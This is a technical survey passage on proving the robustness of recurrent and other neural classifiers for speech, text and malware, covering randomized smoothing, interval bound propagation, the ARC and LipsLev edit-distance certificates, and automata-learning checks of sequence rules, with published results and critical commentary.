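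At σ = 0.02, the median certificate for spoken commands reached 66 dB. If a recording's peak is five times its root-mean-square level, this certificate covers any noise that stays at or below −80 dB relative to the peak on every sample. At that level, the LSTM verifiers certified at most 6% of Speech Commands recordings. Smoothing does far better, but the comparison is uneven because the LSTM had to separate 35 labels instead of 12, the convolutional network was trained on noisy audio, and the smoothing guarantee is probabilistic and covers only the vote.

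Processing after the noise is added also affects certification. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1, the share of spoken commands with a correct, certified label fell from 92% to 80%. The large drop is probably specific to their set-up, because their figures imply a root-mean-square level of 1, at which clipping cuts off the louder parts of a recording even without noise. The certificate still covers changes to the waveform, but it applies to the network and the clipping step together. Likewise, a certificate for Olivier and Raj's filtered transformer would apply to the recogniser and its filter together.

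### Speaker recognition

Published smoothing certificates for speaker recognition also cover networks without recurrence. An early example, *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019), used a convolutional network with three layers. In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (2025), Korzh, Karimov and colleagues certified ECAPA-TDNN, which applies convolutions over time, and a Pyannote model, which processes the waveform with SincNet, a set of learned filters. These systems turn a voice into a vector and find the enrolled speaker whose vector is nearest, so smoothing averages the vectors of the noisy copies instead of counting votes.

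With σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 copies, a certificate took about 30 seconds for the Pyannote model and 120 seconds for ECAPA-TDNN. The radii were only a few thousandths. A radius of 0.004, spread evenly over a three-second recording, is about −95 dB relative to full scale. The method does not exclude recurrent networks. LSTM speaker recognisers were among the first targets of attacks, according to Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. A certificate for a recurrent network would still cover only small changes to an existing recording and, as Korzh and colleagues point out, would not help against synthetic voices.

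*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, for detectors of synthetic speech. Its method tests a detector on many random outputs of a speech generator, or on many random alterations of a recording. From the detector's scores it computes an upper limit on the probability of a wrong verdict, which holds with high confidence. The method needs only those scores, so it would also work on a recurrent detector, although the paper tests it on Wav2Vec2-AASIST, which combines a pretrained speech encoder with a graph-based network. It can handle changes that move the waveform by more than a small distance. But the limit applies only to random cases, and an attacker can search for the rare ones that fail.

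## How are text classifiers proved robust to swapped words?

An attacker can add faint noise to every sample of a recording, but has to change a text by replacing whole words, such as "good" with "great", because words don't vary continuously. A proof for a text classifier therefore often starts with a list of permitted substitutes for each word and has to show that the label stays the same for every combination of choices.

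A 20-word sentence with five choices at each position (the original word and four substitutes) has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A computer that classified a million versions per second would need three years to check them all. If the attacker can change at most three words, only 76,081 versions remain, and the same computer would finish in less than a tenth of a second. Checking every version is hardest for long texts in which any number of words may change. The IMDB film reviews used in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

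### Choosing the substitutes

A text classifier looks up each word in an embedding, a table that assigns a vector to every word and usually places words with similar uses close together. Jia and colleagues chose the substitutes using a separate embedding, adjusted to keep opposites far apart. Each word's substitutes were up to eight of its nearest neighbours within a set distance. In testing only, they also used a language model, which estimates how probable a passage is, to remove substitutes that made the surrounding words much less likely. Training therefore covered a larger set of substitutes than testing.

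The lists came from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which could replace the same word repeatedly and drift from the original meaning. Jia and colleagues prevented this by fixing every list in advance from the original text. They also deleted all words outside the embedding's 50,000-word vocabulary, because these words have no substitutes and a classifier could have gained certified accuracy by relying on them.

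Giving neighbouring words the same vector would be a simpler defence, because swapping them could not affect the output, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Each word's neighbours have neighbours of their own, and every word in such a chain would have to share one vector. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 words would share a single vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

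### From a list of words to a box

To apply interval bound propagation (IBP), the verifier replaces each list with a box, which runs from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate among the listed words' vectors. Suppose that vectors have only two coordinates and that the permitted words are:

- good: (0.6, 0.2)
- fine: (0.5, 0.4)
- great: (0.9, 0.3)

The box then runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. It contains all three words, but also points such as (0.9, 0.4) that correspond to none of them, so a proof may fail even if the classifier handles all three words correctly. Twenty such boxes, one per position, cover all 95 trillion versions of the sentence.

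IBP then computes a range for every number in the network. A weighted sum is highest when the inputs with positive weights are at the upper ends of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the lower ends. Sigmoid and tanh always increase, so the verifier only has to apply them to the two ends of the range. When a gate multiplies two numbers, the highest and lowest products occur where each number is at an end of its range, so the verifier only has to compute four products. If a forget-gate entry lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the stored number between −1 and 2, the products are −0.4, 0.8, −0.6 and 1.2, so the result lies between −0.6 and 1.2.

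These calculations are fast. For a convolutional network, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in five seconds, while an attack program took over three hours on the same reviews.

### Training the network against the bound

With standard training, Jia and colleagues could not certify a single review for their LSTM. They therefore included the bound in the training itself, by minimising

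(1 − κ) × (loss on the original text) + κ × (upper bound on the loss within the boxes)

The loss measures how wrong the network's output is, and κ sets the weight of the worst case. For the LSTM, κ rose to 0.8 during training, and the boxes gradually grew from single points at the original words to full size. With this gradual growth, the LSTM's certified accuracy on reviews set aside for development was 62.5%, compared with 43.7% when the boxes were full size from the start.

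Training can tighten the bounds partly by moving the vectors for substitute words closer together. The classifier first passes each word's vector through a trainable layer, and the verifier draws the boxes around the results. When Jia and colleagues drew the boxes around the original vectors instead, their convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of at most 52.2%.

Training may also move the gates into ranges where uncertainty has little effect. If a sigmoid's input lies between −1 and 1, the gate can take any value from 0.27 to 0.73. If the input lies between 6 and 8, a range of the same width, the gate stays between 0.997 and 1.

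The table shows the LSTM's results on 1,000 IMDB test reviews. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes and combines altered texts to find one the classifier mislabels. Data augmentation means training on each review and four randomly altered copies of it.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Data augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
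| Against the bound | 64.7% | 63.0% |

IBP gives a lower bound on the share of reviews that the LSTM labels correctly in every permitted version, and an attack gives an upper bound. For the LSTM trained against the IBP bound, the two differ by less than two percentage points. For the LSTM trained with data augmentation, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 33%.

The verifiers that bound gates with planes do not change the network's weights, and they completed many fewer proofs when image sequences grew from four frames to seven. The much cruder method used here succeeded on IMDB reviews, which can be hundreds of words long, because the network had learned weights that suit the method.

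The LSTM may still have been using its memory. Jia and colleagues trained another LSTM to recognise whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but these had at most ten words, and the task is much simpler than judging a review.

On IMDB, the LSTM had lower certified accuracy than a convolutional network (74.2%) and even a network that averages the word vectors (68.9%). Jia and colleagues suggest that loose bounds become looser over the LSTM's long chain of computations.

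Certified training also reduces accuracy on unaltered text. Jia and colleagues studied this trade-off on the convolutional network, whose accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. For the LSTM, we can infer from the attack results only that accuracy on unaltered reviews was at least 64.7% after certified training. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long as in standard training.

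In parallel work, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues applied IBP to convolutional and fully connected networks in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), leaving recurrent ones to future work. They limited the number of swaps, so they replaced the boxes with a shape that does not let every word change fully at once. They also checked every combination of up to three typing errors in short film reviews. A network trained on examples from an attack program was 74.9% accurate against that program, but only 25.8% of reviews kept the correct label under every combination. With a network trained against the bound, 73.1% did.

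### Certificates for a ball around each word

Other verifiers treat word vectors like images or sound, letting each coordinate vary by up to ε. This region is called a ball, although it is shaped like a cube. In *Cert-RNN*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) tested such certificates on three text tasks, two of them in security (detecting toxic comments and malicious web addresses).

For each text, they changed one word at a time, or one character in a web address, and found the largest ε they could certify. They took the smallest of these values as the radius for the text. The table gives the average radius over 1,000 correctly classified texts for networks with 32 units.

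| Task | Network | Accuracy | Radius, POPQORN | Radius, Cert-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Plain RNN | 76% | 0.0091 | 0.0207 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 82% | – | 0.0080 |
| Toxic comments | Plain RNN | 90% | 0.0190 | 0.0332 |
| Toxic comments | LSTM | 93% | – | 0.0117 |
| Web addresses | Plain RNN | 94% | 0.0282 | 0.0361 |
| Web addresses | LSTM | 98% | – | 0.0097 |

POPQORN has no results for the LSTMs because it took more than 24 hours to certify a single word. Cert-RNN was also slow on these networks, with a reported running time of almost a week for the web-address LSTM. The smaller radii for LSTMs don't necessarily mean that they are less robust, because the bounds on their gates add error that a plain network avoids.

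A simpler way to check single-character swaps is to run the network on every possible result. The average web address in the data has 48 characters, and the embedding contains 144 different characters, so changing one character can produce at most 48 × 143 = 6,864 other addresses. Classifying all of them would show whether any single swap fools the detector, which a radius of 0.0097 does not show.

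The radii are more useful for comparing defences. Du and colleagues found that the plain network that detects toxic comments had an average radius of 0.0205 without a defence. Two kinds of training on attacked examples raised the average to 0.0238 and 0.0258, while training with IBP raised it to 0.0416.

In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) also searched for real words that change the label. The maximal safe radius is the distance from a text to the nearest point that the network labels differently, whether or not that point is a real text. POPQORN gives a lower bound on this radius for LSTMs, and a related tool does the same for convolutional networks. A search program tries words of a suitable grammatical type, and the distance to any word that changes the label is an upper bound.

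For short film reviews and a common embedding called GloVe, the lower bound averaged 0.7% of the embedding's diameter and the upper bound about 65%. The search apparently found a label-changing word for only 37% of the words tested, and La Malfa and colleagues counted each of the others as a full diameter, which widened the gap. If so, the successful swaps were only about 5% of the diameter away on average, or roughly eight times the lower bound.

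They also found that LSTMs were less robust to changes in the first few words, while convolutional networks showed no such pattern. They attribute this to the LSTM passing the effect of an early word through all later steps. But POPQORN's error also builds up over those steps, so part of the pattern may come from the verifier.

Lin and colleagues (November 2025) perturbed the whole sequence at once in film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the source Du and colleagues also used. The table shows the share of reviews certified with single planes.

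| ε | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51% | 77% | 84% |
| 0.07 | 39% | 48% | 59% |
| 0.09 | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| 0.11 | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| 0.13 | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

DeepPrism and PROVER both took about 22 to 26 seconds per review. RNN-Guard's results need checking because the first five (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0) match its results on spoken digits in the same paper, in the same order, which suggests a copying error.

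### What a ball covers and what it misses

In the example with two coordinates, a ball of radius 0.05 around "good" contains no other word, so a certificate for it doesn't cover any swaps. The ball needs a radius of at least 0.3 to reach "great". If "bad" is at (0.7, 0.0), this larger ball contains it too. A classifier that rightly changes its label when "bad" replaces "good" would then fail the test, even if it handles "great" correctly. The box around "good", "fine" and "great" avoids this problem because its different shape leaves out "bad".

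This can happen with real embeddings. La Malfa and colleagues point out that GloVe places words that appear in similar contexts close together, so "good" may be near "bad". Huang and colleagues note that synonyms can be far apart. When they switched to an embedding adjusted to bring synonyms together, the share of texts they could verify rose by up to 33.2 percentage points.

The radius also depends on the embedding's scale. Doubling every coordinate and halving the weights applied to the embedding leaves the network's output unchanged but doubles the certified ε. DeepPrism's 84% at ε = 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the word embeddings are. Reporting how many real words each ball contains would help.

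La Malfa and colleagues certified some texts for convolutional networks with radii larger than the diameter of the whole embedding. The ball then contained every word, so replacing one particular word in the text with any other could not change the label. These embeddings were small and trained for the task. In another test on convolutional networks, the average certified radius fell from 27.8% of the diameter with five coordinates to 0.2% with 100.

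Balls can also cover small numerical changes to the embedding. If a phone stores every coordinate between −1 and 1 as one of 256 evenly spaced values, rounding changes each coordinate by at most 0.004. A certificate for a ball of radius 0.05 around every word would cover this change, but not the rounding of the network's weights.

### Do the permitted words keep the meaning?

Word lists avoid the problem of balls that contain no other word, but the substitutes aren't always synonyms. In the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues publish, "worst" becomes "toughest", "creepy guy" becomes "terrifying buddy", and "till" becomes "unless" in a sentence about being unable to wait for a DVD to come out. Some of these changes make the text hard to understand, so it is unclear whether the label should stay the same.

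Jia and colleagues defend the lists by citing an earlier study by Alzantot and colleagues, in which people judged that texts altered this way kept their original label. They also use the language model to filter out nonsensical substitutes. However, the filter tests each substitute against the original surrounding words. If "creepy" and "guy" can each change, the certificate also covers both changes together, even if the combination makes no sense.

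The certificate is still valid when some combinations are nonsense, because a label that is the same for every combination in a large set is also the same for the sensible ones. But if a substitute reverses the meaning, the network is wrongly required to give both versions the same label. This may be one reason for the lower ordinary accuracy. Jia and colleagues found that their certified convolutional network was only 86% accurate even on its training reviews, and suggested that the large number of permitted changes may act as noise.

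The lists can also leave out words an attacker would use. In the embedding used by Jia and colleagues, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours close enough to substitute, so the certificate doesn't cover swaps of almost half the vocabulary. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's list. A larger list would cover more attacks but also contain more words that change the meaning. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that judging similarity properly requires considering the context of each swap.

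### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Bouri and Saoud's own method limits how sensitive a network is to its inputs. They tested it on an LSTM, a convolutional network and S4, a newer kind of model that also carries a state from step to step. The method computes a growth bound matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input j anywhere in the permitted range. If a swap changes input j by δⱼ, then

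change in output i ≤ sum over j of Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ|

Training adds the sum of all the entries of M to the loss, which pushes the slopes down. This penalty can be computed without a list of substitutes, but a certificate still requires one because the bound depends on how far each swap moves the word's vector. The LSTM formulas cover only one step, so a certificate for a whole text has to carry the change through all later words.

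Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit T on curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves can change. Their bound is

change in output i ≤ sum of Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ| + ½ × sum of Tᵢⱼₖ·|δⱼ|·|δₖ|

They say that this gives stronger guarantees than M alone. But as written, it cannot give a tighter bound for a given network, because M already limits the slope everywhere. The first sum is therefore a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only increase it.

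For x between 0 and 1, the function x² has a slope of at most 2 and a curvature of exactly 2. If x moves from 0.1 to 0.3, the output changes by 0.08. The bound from M is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and adding the curvature term raises it to 0.44. The curvature term would help if the first sum used the slope at the original input. That slope is 0.2, so the bound would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals the actual change. Any benefit of the published method must therefore come from training, where penalising curvature may produce a smoother network.

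In their introductions, the paper on the slope-based method reports a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, and the paper that adds curvature reports 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset. Neither introduction specifies the kind of network used, so these results can't be compared directly with the 63.0% that Jia and colleagues certified for their LSTM.

For large language models, most of which are transformers, *CluCERT* (2025) uses randomized smoothing that hides words instead of adding noise. It repeatedly keeps a random selection of the words, hides the rest, and counts how often the model gives each label. If a selection contains none of the swapped words, the swaps cannot affect the result. Suppose each selection keeps five words of a 20-word text and an attacker changes two. Both changed words are hidden in 55% of selections, so the attack can affect at most 45%. With two possible labels, the leading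 label is safe if the model gives it for more than 95% of selections. The full theorem also includes a factor for how stable the model's predictions are when the text is reworded without changing its meaning.

The basic argument limits only the number of swaps, so it needs no list of synonyms. Like other forms of smoothing, it would work for an LSTM. Keeping fewer words lowers the share of votes required. Keeping two words instead of five lowers it to 70%, but the model then has to classify the text from only two words.

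## What if words can also be inserted, deleted or repeated?

The certificates for swapped words use one box per position, which works because a swap leaves all the other words in place, but a deletion moves every later word forward one position. If an attacker may delete one word of "a very good film", the first position can hold "a" or "very", the second "very" or "good", the third "good" or "film", and the fourth "film" or nothing. Only five texts are possible, but the boxes allow every combination, including "very very film film". For a 20-word sentence, there are 21 possible texts and about a million combinations.

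Each further deletion adds another word to every box. If the attacker may insert any word anywhere, each box must contain the whole vocabulary. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) likewise point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that if the attacker may replace any character at any position, the boxes contain every sentence of that length, so no proof can succeed. IBP also assumes a fixed input length, but a recurrent network takes one fewer step after a deletion.

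### Edits as rules

For recurrent networks, the main solution comes from Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. Their method, ARC, lets the user describe the permitted edits as rules. Each rule has a pattern to match, a list of replacements and a limit on how often it applies. For example:

- delete "to" or "the", at most once
- replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", at most once

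These two rules turn "to the movie" into nine possible texts, counting the original. The matched parts must not overlap, so no word can change twice. A few small edits can make an ordinary LSTM mislabel a text. One such model correctly labelled "this is pretty dicey material" as negative, but labelled "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material" (with the full stop also repeated) as positive.

The rule language comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). That paper's training method used boxes only for edits that preserve the length. It searched for harmful deletions and duplications without proving anything about them, and it could not handle recurrent networks. The paper also shows that enumeration soon fails, since a string of 300 characters has over 20 billion versions if an attacker may delete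 up to four characters and replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard.

### One range for each position and number of edits

ARC avoids listing the texts by keeping one range of hidden states for each position in the original text and each number of edits used so far. (Here the hidden state includes the LSTM's cell state.) Take "a very good film" again, with a rule that may delete any one word. Let Aⱼ be the state after the first j words with no deletion, and Bⱼ the range of states after the first j words with exactly one deletion. A₀ is the starting state, and there is no B₀. Then

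Aⱼ = LSTM(xⱼ, Aⱼ₋₁)

Bⱼ = smallest box around LSTM(xⱼ, Bⱼ₋₁) and Aⱼ₋₁

The second formula covers the two ways to delete one of the first j words. Either an earlier word was deleted and the network reads xⱼ as usual, or xⱼ is deleted and the state stays at Aⱼ₋₁. The table shows which shortened texts each range covers.

| Words handled | No deletion | One deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a" | (empty text) |
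| 2 | "a very" | "very", "a" |
| 3 | "a very good" | "very good", "a good", "a very" |
| 4 | "a very good film" | "very good film", "a good film", "a very film", "a very good" |

In each row, ARC merges all the texts in the last column into one box. After four words, it has two results, A₄ and B₄, instead of five separate states. It merges these too and computes the range of the network's scores from the combined box.

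This takes seven LSTM steps (four for the A states and three for the B ranges), while running the network on all five texts would take 16. For 20 words, it takes 39 steps instead of 400. If the attacker may delete two words, ARC needs a third column and 57 steps to cover up to 211 texts.

Other rules work the same way. For a duplication, the network reads xⱼ twice, starting from Aⱼ₋₁. For a synonym, it reads a box around the permitted substitutes. With several rules, ARC keeps a range for every combination of how many times each rule has been used, so two rules that can each be used up to twice require nine ranges per position. The amount of computation is proportional to the length of the text, and each added rule multiplies it.

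### What merging loses

A merged box contains states that no edited text produces. In Zhang and colleagues' example, merging the ranges 1 to 2 and 10 to 12 gives 1 to 12, which includes 5. Like the boxes around substitute words, a merged box doesn't capture how its coordinates depend on each other.

The LSTM then processes the impossible states along with the real ones, and ARC merges again at the next word. ARC's bounds are also loose because it uses the same interval rules for the gates as Jia and colleagues. A failed proof doesn't show which edit, if any, would fool the network, because merging loses track of which word changed.

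### Results on film reviews

As with IBP for swapped words, the proofs rarely succeed unless training includes the bound. Zhang and colleagues trained one-directional LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs, and Tree-LSTMs, which combine words along the branches of a sentence's grammatical tree. The first two classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST2 dataset). The Tree-LSTM sorted sentences into five grades of opinion (SST).

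The table shows certified accuracy followed by exact robust accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues found by running the network on every permitted version of each text. Each rule could apply up to twice, and only stop words such as "the" and "of" could be deleted.

| Network | Deletions and synonyms | Duplications and synonyms | Deletions and duplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one direction | 72.5% / 77.0% | 55.4% / 64.0% | 69.4% / 74.6% |
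| LSTM, both directions | 70.9% / 77.5% | 59.8% / 66.4% | 66.2% / 71.8% |
| Tree-LSTM | 30.9% / 41.9% | 17.1% / 37.6% | 19.2% / 40.0% |

The second figure is exact, so the gap between the two consists entirely of robust texts that ARC failed to certify. The gap is 5 to 9 percentage points for the ordinary LSTMs and 11 to 21 for the Tree-LSTM. It may be larger for the Tree-LSTM partly because training gave the worst case a weight of at most 0.1 for that model, but at least 0.5 for the others.

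With standard training, the one-directional LSTM was robust on 55% to 69% of the texts, but ARC could certify at most 4.6%. Training against the bound made the network much easier to verify and somewhat more robust, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered text from 84.6% to between 80.2% and 82.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also took the LSTM trained for up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions and tested it with up to five of each, which gave some texts about 10 billion possible versions. ARC still certified 41.7% of the test texts, and running it on the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average on one graphics card.

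They compared their training with the IBP training of Jia and colleagues on longer IMDB reviews, using LSTMs that read in both directions. The only edits were synonym substitutions, and ARC computed the certificates for all the networks.

| Training | Accuracy | Certified, one synonym | Exact, one synonym | Certified, two synonyms | Exact, two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Jia and colleagues) | 76.8% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
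| ASCC (no certificates) | 82.8% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| ARC | 87.7% / 86.3% | 77.8% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 78.2% |

ARC's two accuracy figures come from separate networks, one trained for each limit. This gives ARC an advantage over the IBP-trained network, which was trained to withstand any number of swaps. ASCC, a 2021 training method that provides no proofs, produced a network that was more robust to two synonym swaps than ARC's. ARC could not certify any reviews for the ASCC network, so someone comparing the two by certified accuracy alone would choose the less robust one.

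ARC's advantage over verifiers with tighter bounds also depends on how the network was trained. On 100 SST2 sentences with up to three synonyms, ARC certified 67% for the network trained with ARC, while POPQORN certified 22% and crashed on 45%. For a normally trained network, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC 5%. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence and ARC took 0.17 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues trained the LSTMs on SST2 for 24 passes through the data and the other networks for 30, but they don't report how long this took. Computing the bound for up to two deletions and two synonyms takes up to 15 LSTM steps per word (nine that read the word unchanged and six that read its substitutes), while reading the text once takes one step per word. A duplication needs two steps where a synonym needs one, and interval arithmetic roughly doubles the work of each step. A graphics card can do much of this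 work in parallel.

### Certificates for any edit up to a limit

ARC needs a list of rules, but an attacker may use edits that nobody listed. Another approach limits only the number of edits. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, between two texts is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify this distance with a method called LipsLev. It computes an upper bound, G, on how much one edit can change the correct label's lead over a rival. If the lead is 2.7 and G is 1, the label does not change under any two edits. The certificate is deterministic and requires only one run of the network.

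G is the product of one factor per layer. To compute these factors, LipsLev extends the edit distance to sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector counts as its length, and replacing it counts as the distance between the old vector and the new one. This suits a convolutional network, where each character affects only a few neighbouring windows. Deleting a character shifts all the later windows, but the network adds up its results over all positions, so the shift itself doesn't change the total. In an LSTM, a changed character can affect every later state, and the published formulas don't cover this case.

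The networks tested had one convolutional layer and read text character by character. For each dataset, the table shows the network version on which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit. The exact figures come from trying every edit.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Exact, one edit | IBP, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 29.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
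| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second or less per text. IBP took longer than trying every edit, because it had to run the network's first layers on each edited text before it could build a box. For a single edit, exhaustive checking is therefore exact and often practical. This also applies to the LSTM that detects malicious web addresses, since allowing insertions and deletions only about doubles the number of addresses to check. LipsLev becomes useful for two or more edits, although it still certifies few texts there outside Fake-News.

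The training also greatly reduces accuracy, because LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's factor to keep G at 1 or below. On SST-2, this lowered validation accuracy from 86–89% to 63–67%. Always choosing the more common label would give 55.7%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues have not extended the method to transformers, and their experiments don't include recurrent networks or malware. The 2026 tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* still describes their work as a first step for language.

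### Voting over shortened copies

Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite an earlier method, *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023), that covers insertions and deletions for any kind of network. It is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes each element of the input with probability p instead of adding noise. It runs the network on many shortened copies and takes a vote.

Deletion alone is enough to protect against insertions and replacements. If an attacker changes r elements, all of them disappear from a copy with probability pʳ. What remains could equally have come from the original. The label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and with a simple majority vote the label is safe if

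share − (1 − pʳ) > 1/2

Suppose p is 0.8 and the label wins 95% of the votes. Two edits can lower this to 59% at worst, but three could lower it to 46%, so the certificate covers two edits. With p this high, a 20-word text has only four words left on average. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) identifies replacements as the worst case for such a vote, since each one removes an original element and adds a new one.

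Long inputs can lose a much larger fraction of their elements. The main test of RS-Del is on malware, where attackers insert or alter bytes to make a malicious program look harmless. With MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes, Huang and colleagues certified 91% accuracy against up to 128 byte edits. By the formula above, a majority vote can cover 128 edits only if p is at least 0.9946, and at that value a million-byte program would keep about 5,400 bytes.

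RS-Del's certificate took roughly a thousand runs per program, while trying every edit would take more than 10³⁰⁸. ARC could not realistically handle this task, because with separate rules for inserting, deleting and replacing a byte, each with a limit of 128, it would need over two million ranges per position. Like other smoothing certificates, though, RS-Del's are probabilistic and cover only the vote. An attacker can also exceed the limit by appending a few thousand bytes.

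*CERT-ED* (2024) applied random deletion to text classification. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, since longer texts can lose a larger share of their words. On four language tasks, this increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A text of 300 words with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 15 million single-word replacements, so each extra edit adds roughly seven orders of magnitude, and 30 orders correspond to only four or five more edits.

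Random deletion needs only the network's outputs, so it would work unchanged for an LSTM, which would also have shorter sequences to process. There seem to be no published tests of it on a recurrent network, for malware or for text.

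## How are rules about whole sequences checked?

Some requirements apply to every possible sequence, however long, not only to small changes to one input. For example, a web shop might require that its monitoring software never accept a session in which a purchase comes before the login.

Researchers usually write rules about whole sequences as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. A set of sequences is a regular language if some finite-state machine accepts exactly those sequences.

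Standard algorithms can check whether one machine accepts only sequences that another machine also accepts. They are impractical for a recurrent network because its hidden state can take too many values. Even a hidden state of 32 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can take up to 2¹⁰²⁴ values.

### Learning a machine from the network's answers

Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn a small machine that imitates the network and use the rule to decide when to refine it. The method needs only the network's yes-or-no answers, so it works for LSTMs without any bounds on their gates. It repeats four steps:

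1. Run the network on selected sequences and build a machine that gives the same answers.
2. Check whether the machine accepts any sequence that the rule forbids.
3. If it does, run the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it too, report a violation. Otherwise, correct the machine and return to step 2.
4. If the machine obeys the rule, compare it with the network on random sequences. If the network accepts one that the machine rejects, correct the machine and return to step 2. Otherwise, report that the rule holds.

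Suppose that sessions consist of two symbols, L for a login and B for a purchase, and that every accepted session must start with L. The learning algorithm, L*, begins with five short sessions:

| Session | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| (empty) | reject |
| L | accept |
| B | reject |
| LL | accept |
| LB | accept |

A machine with two states can reproduce these answers. It starts in a rejecting state, and L moves it to an accepting state, where it stays. B leaves it in the starting state, because the network has so far treated B like the empty session.

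This machine accepts BL, which the rule forbids, so the next step is to run the network on BL. If the network accepts it, the violation is real and the search ends. If the network rejects it, the machine is wrong and must treat a session that starts with B differently from an empty one. If the network's next eight runs also satisfy the rule, L* adds a third state, which the machine enters when a session starts with B and then never leaves. The new machine satisfies the rule, and the comparison on random sessions begins.

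### What a pass guarantees

A reported violation is certain because the network has accepted the forbidden sequence. A pass shows only that, with confidence of at least 1 − γ, a random sequence breaks the rule with probability below ε.

Suppose the network wrongly accepts a random sequence with probability ε or more. The chance that N random sequences all miss the problem is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). This bound equals γ when the sample size N is ln(1/γ)/ε. The main experiments use ε = γ = 0.0005, which gives an N of about 15,200. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use slightly more, about 16,600 for the first comparison, because each repeated comparison adds another chance of a false pass.

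The guarantee depends on how the random sequences are drawn. The network in the example might wrongly accept any session that starts with 20 purchases. If L and B are equally likely, fewer than one random session in a million starts this way, so 16,600 samples would almost certainly miss the fault, but an attacker who knew about it could trigger it every time.

Plain random testing gives the same guarantee as learning a machine when neither finds a violation, but learning a machine can make violations much quicker to find.

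### Tests on trained networks

Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random machines with up to 30 states and trained an LSTM to imitate each one. They checked the LSTMs against 138 rules, with a limit of ten minutes per check. Each rule allowed every sequence the original machine accepted and some others, so any violation was an error by the LSTM.

| Method | Rules found broken | Average length of violation | Average runs of the network | Average time |
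|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 111 | 286,063 | 92 s |
| Learn the whole machine, then check it | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 | 444 s |
| Learn and check in turn | 109 | 11 | 28,318 | 21 s |

Learning and checking in turn was over four times as fast as random testing, but for at least 13 rules it missed violations that random testing found. These misses don't contradict the guarantee, since the violations may have been rarer than one sequence in 2,000, and some checks may have run out of time.

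The learned machine can also show a pattern behind a mistake. In one case the violation was *abcee*, whose first four letters formed a loop in the machine. The LSTM wrongly accepted the sequence with that loop repeated any number of times from 1 to 100. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found such patterns for 81 of the 109 violations.

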